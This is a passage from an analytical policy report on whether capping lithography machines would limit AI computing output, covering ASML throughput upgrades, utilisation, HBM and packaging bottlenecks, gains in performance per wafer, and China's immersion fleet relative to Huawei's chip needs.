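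A regulator could respond by also capping immersion machines, and then dry ones. But each less advanced class would bring in more plants that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and inspectors would have to visit all of them to limit the few that could make AI processors. Even a cap on every class of lithography machine would leave out deposition, etching and pattern-shaping machines.

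## How much more can a machine already installed produce?

ASML keeps selling upgrades that speed up lithography machines it has already delivered. An owner under a cap can buy these upgrades, cut the time its machines spend broken or idle, and expose some layers with less light, all without adding a machine. If the cap allows replacements, the owner can also swap old models for new ones that are up to twice as fast.

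### Rated speed by model

A machine's throughput rating depends on the dose assumed, which is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist, measured in millijoules (mJ/cm²). A higher dose takes longer to deliver, so the machine finishes fewer wafers per hour. In *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) rate recent machines at 30 mJ/cm² on a wafer with 96 full-size exposures. The table combines their figures with ASML's later announcements.

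| EUV machine | Rated wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | How an owner gets this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | Presumably 30 | New machine |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | Presumably 30 | New machine |
| 3400 models with upgrade packages | 137 to 160 | Presumably 30 | Upgrade |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | New machine |
| NXE:3600D with a more reflective mirror | 185 | 30 | Shown at ASML in late 2022 |
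| NXE:3800E, first deliveries | 195 | 30 | New machine |
| NXE:3800E, 2025 and 2026 | 220, then 230 | 30 | Upgrade |
| NXE:3800F, from 2027 | 260 | Presumably 30 | New machine |
| Machine with a 1,000-watt light source, 2030 or 2031 | 330 | Not stated | Not yet settled |

Older figures can mislead, because ASML rated its first EUV machines at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 125 wafers per hour as the rate at which chipmakers could start volume production in 2018, while the later slides list 112 for the 3400B, the model of that time. The figures probably differ because they assume different doses. A regulator who mixed the two kinds of rating would wrongly conclude that the machines had become slower.

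The latest 3800E upgrade adds 10 wafers per hour. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2026 that the new speed was "available immediately to all customers", according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026). ASML (2026) explained in July that its upgrades rely heavily on software, so they take little machine time and raise output at once. An inspector walking past an upgraded machine would not see the change and would have to look for it in ASML's sales records.

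ASML sells upgrades for every version of its standard EUV and immersion machines, Fouquet said in ASML's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million above the company's forecast, mainly because of upgrades, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Many of the customers buying upgrades have run out of cleanroom space or can't get new machines soon enough, so they are already acting much as they would if the number of machines they could install were capped.

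The bigger jumps in speed have needed new hardware. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, that model is faster because of a stronger light source and a new bottom module, which contains the wafer stages and the wafer-loading robot. The owner of a 3600D therefore had to buy a new machine to go from 160 wafers per hour to 220. The improved 3600D that ASML demonstrated was only 16% faster than the standard one.

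New machines get faster from year to year. ASML plans to build 30% more EUV machines in 2027 than it ships in 2026, and together the 2027 machines should supply about 45% more wafer capacity, so the average new machine will be about 12% faster. ASML also plans to raise the speed of its main immersion models to 330 wafers per hour in 2027, a fifth more than the top speed of 275 that AnandTech reported for earlier models.

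### Whether the 1,000-watt source can go into old machines

The lasers in ASML's latest commercial EUV light sources hit 60,000 tin droplets a second, and the sources produce up to about 600 watts. In April 2025 the company demonstrated 1,000 watts by raising the rate to 100,000 droplets a second and adding a laser pulse that shapes each droplet before the main pulse vaporises it. ASML expects this to allow 330 wafers per hour. Techzine, drawing on a Reuters interview from February 2026, gives the date as 2030, while ASML (2026) said 2031 in April 2026.

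It is unclear whether machines already installed could be upgraded with the more powerful light source. TechSpot reports that Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, called the advance compatible with the company's existing hardware architecture, but that is not a promise of an upgrade kit for delivered machines. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML, when asked, could not confirm that upgrades would be possible. The rest of the machine also has to change, because it must withstand the extra power permanently and move the masks faster.

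By a rough estimate, a more powerful light source would not be enough on its own to reach 330 wafers per hour. At 220 wafers per hour, a machine spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer. If it spends two-thirds of that time exposing and the rest moving between exposures and changing wafers, raising the source's power from 600 to 1,000 watts would cut the exposure time from 10.9 to 6.5 seconds and increase output to 300 wafers per hour. Faster stages would have to supply the other 30.

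Until ASML says otherwise, a regulator should treat 330 wafers per hour as the speed of a new machine, and a partial upgrade of the 3800E as a real possibility for the 2030s. A full upgrade from 230 to 330 wafers per hour would raise a fleet's output by 43% without changing the number of machines. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that throughput should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers per hour.

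### What machines manage in production

Maas and colleagues also give the total number of wafers that chipmakers had exposed on EUV machines at the end of each year, and the number of machines ASML had shipped. Dividing one by the other gives the best available measure of what an average machine really does. (The totals count exposure passes, not finished wafers.)

| Year | EUV wafer exposures | Machines shipped, average over the year | Exposures per machine |
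|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 230,000 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 310,000 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 340,000 |

The 2022 figure equals 39 wafers per hour over the whole year, about a quarter of the 3600D's rating. That fraction understates how heavily the machines were used, because the fleet included slower models and some machines were still being set up or used for research. Counting only machines shipped by ASML at least six months earlier raises the 2022 figure to about 410,000 wafers.

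These numbers help with the earlier disagreement over machines per gigawatt. Patel's 75 wafers per hour implies 591,000 passes per machine a year, while the SK Hynix order suggested 300,000. If output per machine has grown by 10% a year since 2022, an average machine now makes 500,000 to 600,000 passes a year, which supports Patel's figure.

The best machines expose far more wafers than the average one. In June 2022 one 3600D exposed more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week. That is 76% of its rated throughput, and would add up to more than a million wafers if sustained for a year. Only 51 machines exposed at least half a million wafers in 2022, up from 15 the year before and one in 2020.

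Dose explains part of the gap between rated and actual throughput. In *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, an article for SemiAnalysis, Patel (2022) accused ASML of consistently overstating throughput by assuming 20 mJ/cm² when chip plants usually use more. He had heard that Samsung used as much as 60 mJ/cm² in production. Rating at 30 mJ/cm² only partly answers this complaint, because the resists discussed in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, slides by ASML engineers van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, need between 35 and 63 mJ/cm².

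A 3600D at its rated speed takes 22.5 seconds per wafer. If it spends 15 of those seconds exposing the wafer, doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² adds another 15 seconds and cuts throughput from 160 to 96 wafers per hour. A plant that found a resist needing 45 mJ/cm² instead of 60 would raise throughput from 96 to 120 wafers per hour, a 25% gain if yield held up. This gain would not appear in ASML's records.

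A machine's output also depends on the layout of the wafer. ASML's rating is based on 96 exposures per wafer, each filling the largest possible area. A single 6.65 cm² AI die takes up 78% of that area, so the plant needs around 120 exposures to cover the wafer. The machine exposes the same total area of silicon but stops, turns round and starts again about 25 more times.

Breakdowns and maintenance take a smaller share. Standard EUV machines are usually fit to run about 90% to 95% of the time, so going from the bottom of that range to the top would add less than 6% to output. High-NA machines are less mature. ASML said in April 2026 that they were fit to run more than 80% of the time, according to EarningsBeat's *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML) Announced Q1 2026 Earnings on April 15, 2026* (2026). Going from 80% to 90% would raise their output by an eighth.

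### Capacity that a slump hides

Utilisation can change much faster than any of these, because it depends on orders. In the first quarter of 2023, when demand for chips was weak, an average EUV machine exposed about 70,000 wafers, down from an average of about 84,000 per quarter in 2022. The drop is roughly a sixth, but the wafer totals behind these averages are rounded to the nearest million, so the true figure could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a quarter. The fleet's total output stayed flat even though ASML was still adding machines to it.

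Utilisation at an individual plant can fall much further. The hypothetical plant's ten machines made 10 million passes in year 1 at 85% utilisation. If weak orders had cut utilisation to 45%, they would have made 5.3 million. A regulator using that year as the baseline would have seen output per machine rise by 89% when orders recovered and utilisation returned to 85%, with the same machines running at the same speed.

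An owner who knew when the regulator would measure output would also have a reason to idle machines. The lower the measured output per machine, the more machines the regulator would permit for a given amount of computing. Basing the cap on what the machines could make at full utilisation avoids this problem, but the regulator would then need an accurate figure for their effective speed.

### Larger masks for the newest machines

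High-NA machines print only half the usual area per exposure because their optics shrink the pattern on a standard 6-inch mask eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. Van Schoot and colleagues explain that ASML designed the stage that carries the mask to accelerate about four times as hard as on a standard machine, to keep up the machines' speed despite the extra exposures.

On 7 September 2026 ASML and TSMC set up an initiative to move the industry to 12-inch masks, which would restore the full area. The initiative aims to have a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and High-NA machines using them in production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Intel and Samsung also backed the change, but only TSMC gave a schedule for it (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*).

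ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects larger masks to raise the productivity of High-NA machines by 40%, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). That is within the 23–50% range Intel had given. A machine that now handles about 175 wafers an hour would handle about 245, a little more than today's 3800E. Pieters said the gain depends on the industry managing the change, and mask makers and suppliers would first have to replace much of their own equipment.

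The 40% gain expected from 2033 probably won't come as an upgrade to installed machines. ASML refers to "12-inch High-NA lithography systems", which suggests new machines, and a stage built for a 6-inch mask can't hold one twice as long. An owner would need a new machine or a very thorough rebuild. A cap that allowed replacements would still let the owner get the gain.

### When the supplier stops servicing

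Output per machine can also fall. The MATCH Act would stop companies from servicing equipment in the Chinese plants it covers, and people disagree sharply about the effects.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that losing maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet of immersion machines within a year, but does not estimate by how much. It says that only ASML can do the specialised work, and cites one unnamed industry expert who says the machines need a visit from the company about every six months.

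ASML's description of its support work makes the dependence plausible. At an EUV site in Arizona, its engineers work in shifts around the clock. They solve about 95% of problems locally and turn to colleagues in other regions for the rest. Immersion machines are simpler and older, but losing this help would probably affect a Chinese plant long before the six months were up.

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, makes the opposite case in *Lithography War*. He estimates that China has 350 advanced immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. He argues that once ASML withdrew, the local toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna would be free to service the machines, take them apart and collect the data they generate, which even the plants running them can't see now. It could use that data to develop its own machines.

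The two arguments could both be right, because they are mostly about different periods. CNAS is describing the first year, while the engineer is worried about what China would have learned several years later. He also thinks China is a long way from building advanced immersion machines by itself, which suggests it would not quickly learn to maintain them without ASML. CNAS therefore has the better argument about the first year, though Chinese plants have had plenty of warning and may have stocked up on spare parts.

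Owners could also strip some machines for parts to keep the others running. If a plant took apart three of its ten machines and kept seven running, its output would fall by 30%. An inspector would still record ten machines unless the cap counted only working ones. The remaining machines would get no more upgrades from ASML either, so any further gains in speed would have to come from local engineers.

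### A range for the yearly change

For a fleet that keeps the same machines and has full support from ASML, output growth of 5% to 10% a year seems reasonable. The 3800E went from 195 to 230 wafers per hour in about two years, or roughly 9% a year, but upgrades become scarcer as a model ages. The 3400C's upgrade packages added at most 19% in total. Better resists and fewer stoppages can add a few percentage points. The hypothetical plant's machines went from 1.0 to 1.2 million passes in three years, a gain of about 6% a year.

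Replacing older machines with newer models raises output per machine. The best rating for a standard EUV machine rose by about 9% a year between the 3400B in 2018 and the 3800E in 2026, and would rise by 7% or 8% a year if ASML reached 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Owners also learn to run the machines better. Exposures per machine across the EUV fleet grew by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2022, or 14% excluding the newest deliveries. EUV was still new then, and most of that growth came in the first year.

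| Situation | Change in exposure passes per machine |
|---|---|
| Same machines, with servicing and upgrades | +5% to +10% a year |
| Owner also replaces old machines with new models | +10% to +20% a year |
| Orders return to a half-idle fleet | Up to about +90%, once |
| Supplier stops servicing | −10% to −35% in the first year |

The last row assumes that availability falls from 90% to between 80% and 60%. That range is a guess, because neither side of the argument gives a figure. After the first year, the direction of change depends on how fast local engineers learn. For a normal, well-supported fleet whose owner may replace machines, 10% a year is a sensible planning figure. At that rate, the number of exposure passes from a fixed number of machines would double in a little over seven years.

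## How far can AI computing output grow while wafer output stays fixed?

Better yields, fewer exposure passes and faster machines let a capped fleet of equipment produce more wafers or good dies. AI computing output can also grow even if neither increases, because a plant can make AI chips on wafers it previously used for phone and PC chips, and designers can get more computing out of each wafer.

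### What AI chips used in 2025

An AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging. Nearly all leading designs use TSMC's CoWoS process for the packaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies, meaning those made on 3 to 5 nm processes.

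No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately. For supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result to include TSMC's rivals. It measured HBM in dollars, using market-size figures from the memory maker Micron, and took packaging capacity from industry reports. For demand, it estimated how many chips the designers sold or held in stock, and used die size, yield and memory to calculate the supplies each chip needed. It also shifted the dates to account for the months between making a logic die and selling the finished chip. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reported the median.

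Epoch AI's quarterly version of the data gives slightly different shares, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of packaging and 10% of advanced logic. The two logic figures differ mainly because they compare AI demand with different totals. The earlier figure uses a 16-week lag and a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the quarterly figure uses a ten-week lag and quarterly totals that add up to 3.8 million. Both imply that AI chips used roughly 400,000 wafers.

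The quarterly figures also suggest that the bottleneck moved during the year:

| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

AI designers' high share of HBM purchases doesn't prove a shortage, because hardly anything except AI chips uses HBM and they would buy most of it even in a glut. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make for the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck was packaging until early 2025 and memory after that, and that logic was a softer constraint because AI designers could outbid other customers for wafers.

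### An eightfold rise, if memory kept up

If AI chip designers had taken every advanced logic wafer in 2025, instead of an estimated 12%, their supply of logic dies could have risen about eightfold without any new lithography machines. Using the 10% estimate of their share, it could have risen tenfold. Phones, PCs and everything else would have had to use older processes.

AI designers can afford to bid for more wafers. Logic made up only $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on components in 2025, so paying double for it would have raised the total by about 13%. Memory is a much bigger expense, and its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

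The reallocation of wafers to AI chips was already well under way. In 2025, the number of logic wafers used for AI chips grew to about 2.2 times its 2024 level. The world's output of advanced wafers grew by 53%, and AI's share of them rose by 41%, from 7.1% to 10%, so the larger share contributed almost as much as the extra wafers did.

TSMC doesn't always allocate capacity to the highest bidder, though. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Patel says that TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for its general-purpose processors than for its AI chips, because it expects the processor business to be more stable. A government that wanted AI chips badly enough could overrule these preferences.

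Eight times as many logic dies would also need eight times as much packaging and HBM. Memory makers can shift wafers from phone and PC DRAM to HBM, because HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the newest generation may take nearly four times as many.

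They calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But each bit of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a bit of consumer DRAM, so turning the freed wafers into HBM would add only 20% to 27% to the HBM supply. Even if the world stopped making consumer devices, HBM output would only about double. With wafer output fixed and the same amount of memory in each chip, AI designers could therefore make only about twice as many chips, however many logic wafers they took from phones.

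Designers can respond by putting less memory in each chip. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported in August that Nvidia was testing versions of its forthcoming Rubin Ultra chip with much less HBM. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported a move from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of eight. If the dies are the same size, the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more chips. The useful gain would be smaller, because a large AI model might have to run across more chips to fit in memory.

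华尔街见闻's *机构：DRAM供不应求将延续至2027年，英伟达正考虑下调Rubin Ultra的HBM配置*, citing TrendForce, reports that some cloud companies are also considering less HBM for their own chips, which makes a general shortage the more likely explanation for the change. It also mentions doubts about when the newest HBM will pass its tests, so shortage may not be the only reason.

### How much room was left in 2026

By 2026, far less logic capacity was left for AI to take from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Giving AI all of those wafers would multiply its supply of them by about 1.7 in 2026, or 1.2 in 2027.

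This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 12% from a year earlier. Epoch AI counted only AI chips, as a share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues also include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI systems, and they look only at 3 nm, which Nvidia is moving to with Rubin. At the production rates of late 2025, 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers would be about a quarter of its 3 and 5 nm wafers combined. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a version of the 5 nm process, would add to that share. So AI could perhaps still triple its supply of 3 and 5 nm wafers.

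The wider pool is the better guide to what could happen under a long-lasting cap. TSMC says its 5, 4 and 3 nm processes share 85–90% of their equipment, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), and the company is already converting older lines to 3 nm. Conversion takes time, so the narrower pool is a better guide to the next few months.

Patel went further, saying in March 2026 that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up. That month, Chiam and colleagues, writing for Patel's own firm, described phones as a possible "release valve". They estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that moving a quarter of these to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s. Patel's statement is too strong if taken literally, but makes more sense as a claim about growth. If AI's use of logic wafers keeps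 growing 2.2-fold a year, it will use up a 1.7-fold margin in about eight months, and even an eightfold margin would last less than three years.

CNAS reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It found that logic wafers and memory were both limiting AI chip production, that packaging was becoming less of a constraint, and that AI companies had less and less room to grow by outbidding other industries. It also says that electric power was the most common constraint on AI in 2024 and 2025. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's account of what limited chip production, because CNAS was asking what limited the supply of working data centres.

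More recent evidence mostly supports CNAS on logic and memory. In October 2026, TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TrendForce forecasts that the price of HBM will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A price that more than doubles in a year is good evidence of a shortage.

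Sources differ more on packaging. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that CoWoS supply was still tight. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites TrendForce's projection that the gap between demand and supply would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. These can both be true, because supply would still fall short of demand with a 10% gap.

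Phones have not disappeared from TSMC's plants. They provided 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 68% from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. If TSMC gave all the phone capacity to high-performance computing, that category would grow by only about 31%. (Revenue is a rough guide to wafers, because prices differ.)

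### More computing from each wafer

Shifting wafers from other chips to AI can raise AI computing output only until AI has every wafer, but that limit doesn't apply to performance per wafer. Nvidia's recent chips show how fast performance per wafer has grown. Each large die in these chips covers about 8 cm², so a wafer holds about the same number of dies whichever chip it is used for. At equal yield, performance per wafer therefore rises roughly in proportion to performance per die.

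All operations counted in the table are 16-bit. IFP estimates that 75,000 B200s (Blackwell chips) have 1.7 times the performance of 100,000 H200s, or about 2.27 times per chip. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100. The Rubin figure is a round number from Patel.

| Chip | TSMC process | Trillion operations per second | Large dies | Per die | Gain per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 1 | 312 | |
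| H100 (2022) | 5 nm family | about 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 times |
| B200 (2024) | 5 nm family | about 2,270 | 2 | 1,130 | 1.1 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | about 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 | 2.2 times |

Performance per die rose eightfold in six years, or about 41% a year. The growth was very uneven. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100 but uses twice as much silicon, so each wafer supplies only about 13% more computing.

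Denser processes account for the smaller part of the gain. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion, on dies of almost the same size, so density explains a factor of about 1.5 out of 3.2. The B200 uses a revised version of the H100's process, so little of its gain comes from density. For Rubin, Patel and Ahmad estimate that 3 nm chips are typically 1.3 times as dense as 5 nm ones, which leaves a factor of 1.7 from other sources. Over the six years, the density gains multiply to a factor of about 1.9, and everything else contributed about 4.1. Most of the latter came from better design, but some came from running the chips at higher power, which helps only where electricity is available.

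Density added about 11% a year, and other improvements added about 27%. A country that could never move to a finer process might therefore keep much of the growth, at least until its designers could no longer improve chips made on the old one. Finer processes also take more machine time per wafer. With 20 EUV passes per wafer at 3 nm and 14 at 5 nm, Rubin's gain over the B200 is 2.2 times per wafer but about 1.5 times per EUV pass.

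Chipmakers often advertise much larger gains, partly because they switch to less precise numbers. *The Reticle Limit* by sweatyspice explains that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's raw speed. If that held for both steps from 16 bits to four, Rubin would do about 10,000 trillion operations per second per die. That is 32 times the A100's 16-bit rate, but a Rubin die is only eight times as fast when both chips use 16-bit numbers. Further gains of this kind will be hard to get, because models can't lose many more bits and still work.

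Gains from density and design count fully as computing capacity, because the chip does the same calculation faster. Gains from lower precision count only where the model still works about as well, which happens more often when running a finished model than when training a new one. A regulator could reasonably measure the yearly trend at a fixed precision and allow separately for a one-off gain of up to four times from lower precision. US export rules similarly multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged.

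If memory is the scarce input, performance per gigabyte of HBM matters more than performance per wafer of logic:

| Chip | HBM (gigabytes) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 12.5 |
| H200 | 141 | 7.1 |
| B200 | 192 | 11.8 |
| Rubin | 288 | 17.4 |

From the H100 to Rubin, performance per die rose by a factor of 2.5, but performance per gigabyte of memory rose by a factor of only 1.4, or about 9% a year. The per-gigabyte figure depends heavily on the baseline, and would be about 2.4 if measured from the H200. Still, designers have used much of the extra silicon performance in ways that need more memory, so a memory shortage would considerably slow growth in computing output.

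### Workers as a limit

A shortage of skilled workers, rather than of machines, memory or packaging, may limit chip production in the long run. Negele and colleagues calculated that such a shortage would cap total operations at 10³⁶ by 2034. They think this makes some scenarios of near-term transformative AI less likely, though they consider a large expansion of production plausible.

That ceiling is extremely high. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* estimated that current chip production adds roughly 10²² operations per second of capacity each year. If production tripled every year from 2026 and every chip ran without a break, together they would have done less than 5 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, about a two-hundredth of the ceiling. The finding about workers is more useful here than the number. A shortage of engineers would slow the construction of new plants, but a cap on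 machines would stop most new plants anyway, and their engineers could work on getting more out of the existing ones.

The largest AI models could also keep growing for a while if production stayed fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chip production is unlikely to stop the scaling of the largest models before 2030 if investment continues, partly because big companies can take a larger share of the chips. The report cites an estimate that a single company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company that went from 10% to 40% would have four times as much computing, even if the world's total stayed the same.

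### When a lithography cap limits AI output

A cap on the machines that make logic chips reduces AI output only once AI chips use most of the wafers those machines can finish. Until then, the owner can maintain AI chip output by making fewer phone chips. The table shows how much logic capacity a regulator could remove before the owner had to make fewer wafers for AI, if the owner always gave AI chips priority.

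| Capacity considered | AI's share | Capacity removable without affecting AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 nm, 2025 | about 12% | 88% |
| 3 nm, 2026 | just under 60% | about 40% |
| 3 nm, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 14% |

A cap on logic machines in 2025 would therefore have hurt phone buyers long before it hurt AI developers. By 2027, such a cap could limit AI computing output almost immediately, at least until TSMC converts more 5 nm lines.

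A cap that also covered memory makers' EUV machines would start to limit computing output sooner. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. These offers suggest that lithography is part of what limits memory production. But a company that makes only logic chips could comply with such a cap and buy its memory from abroad, an option that China has largely lost.

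In 2025, a cap on packaging equipment would have reduced AI chip output sooner than a cap on other equipment. If a regulator had frozen TSMC's CoWoS capacity at its end-of-2024 level of about 39,000 wafers a month, TSMC could have supplied about 468,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. The four designers used about 560,000 that year, so AI chip output would have been about a sixth lower. Freezing the logic plants on the same day would have left AI designers with more than eight times the wafers they needed. The packaging cap would also not have affected phones, which don't use CoWoS.

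A cap on packaging equipment would probably not have held for long. TSMC's packaging capacity grew more than fourfold in the two years to the end of 2025, so this equipment is evidently much easier to add than a new chip plant. Other companies can also package chips. Amkor has packaged Nvidia's, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS method. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is paying suppliers to add packaging, testing and other capacity for 2027 and 2028. A cap would have to cover all these companies and every packaging method they use.

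HBM is a better target because only three companies make it. A cap on the equipment that stacks and bonds HBM dies would limit AI chips without limiting ordinary DRAM, and it would reduce output immediately as long as memory remained the scarcest input. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Designers would respond by using less memory per chip, as Nvidia may already be doing with Rubin Ultra, so the regulator would have to track the amount of HBM in each chip as well as the number of stacking machines each company had.

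## What does China's immersion lithography fleet show?

China is the closest thing to a real test of whether the number of machines tracks computing output. It has no commercial EUV machines, so its plants make all their advanced chips on immersion machines, and outsiders know roughly how many of those it has. That number is a poor guide to China's AI output. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, could probably get all the logic dies it needs for 2026 from about 3% of the fleet.

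### How many machines China has

@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, put the fleet at 350 immersion machines in November 2026, but didn't explain how he got that number. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) worked from sales. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its sales of that type, so they probably bought about 90.

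The 2024 purchases alone would therefore be about a quarter of the fleet. China imported another 95 DUV machines in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), though that number includes older types that don't use water. If the estimate of 350 is right and nobody scrapped any machines, China had at most 260 immersion machines at the start of 2024, or at most 165 if all its 2025 imports were immersion machines. The fleet has therefore grown by at least a third in under three years, and may have doubled.

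Chinese-made machines have added little to the fleet so far. TrendForce reports that the state-backed programme is targeting around five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

### Checking the Institute's calculation

AEI estimated in April 2026 that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafer starts. The estimate starts from a speed of 275 wafers per hour. A machine running at that speed for all 8,760 hours in a year would make 2.4 million exposure passes, which AEI calls a theoretical ceiling.

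Ninety such machines would make 217 million passes a year. The Institute doesn't show how it converted these into wafers, but it says that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that a plant without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. That makes 92 to 116 passes per wafer, or 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers a year. If older machines could run a third of the passes, the total would be 2.8 to 3.5 million wafers. "Several million" is therefore about right as a ceiling.

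Real output would be much lower. The average EUV machine ran at about a quarter of its rated speed in 2022, and one of the best ran at 76% for a week. Immersion machines are more mature, so half their rated speed is a reasonable guess. At that speed, each machine could make 1.2 million passes a year, enough to finish 12,000 advanced wafers a year, or 1,000 a month, at 100 passes per wafer. The 90 machines could finish about 1.1 million wafers a year, and the whole fleet 4.2 million.

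### The wafers Huawei needs

Huawei planned to raise output of its Ascend AI chips to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story in Gulf News. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, contains two of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, excluding partial dies at its round edge.

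The table uses a yield of 20%, the low figure that AEI cites for SMIC's 5 nm process, and a yield of 40%, which is an assumption for a more mature process.

| Die size | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 1.6 million dies | Immersion machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 20% | 16 | 100,000 | 8 |
| 665 mm² | 40% | 32 | 50,000 | 4 |
| 400 mm² | 20% | 29 | 56,000 | 5 |
| 400 mm² | 40% | 57 | 28,000 | 2 |

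Even in the worst case, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers, about a twentieth of the lowest reading of the Institute's ceiling for the 2024 purchases alone. The true requirement is smaller, because the target of 1.6 million dies includes some that Huawei already had in stock. AEI concluded that China's fleet could almost certainly print them all, and these numbers strongly support that conclusion. The size of the fleet therefore can't have determined the target.

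### Where the rest of the fleet goes

Most of the machines make older chips or memory. TrendForce reported that SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month. That equals about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced plants use. Even the higher estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity, 45,000 wafers a month, is about a tenth of that. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, can process more than 250,000 wafers a month and also needs lithography machines.

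These older lines are busy. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its co-chief executive credited a record third quarter partly to AI-related orders for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). A data centre needs many such chips, and a plant can make most of them on older processes. SMIC would therefore lose good business if it moved machines from these lines to AI processors, though the Chinese government could order it to do so.

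The next table gives capacity at each step from the whole fleet down to Huawei's AI chips. The last row combines Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 with the yields worked out below.

| Stage | Advanced wafers per year |
|---|---|
| 350 machines at their full rated speed | 8.4 million |
| 350 machines at half that speed | 4.2 million |
| Advanced wafers in 2026, lowest and highest estimates | 240,000 to 630,000 |
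| Wafers for 1.5 million Ascends | about 130,000 |

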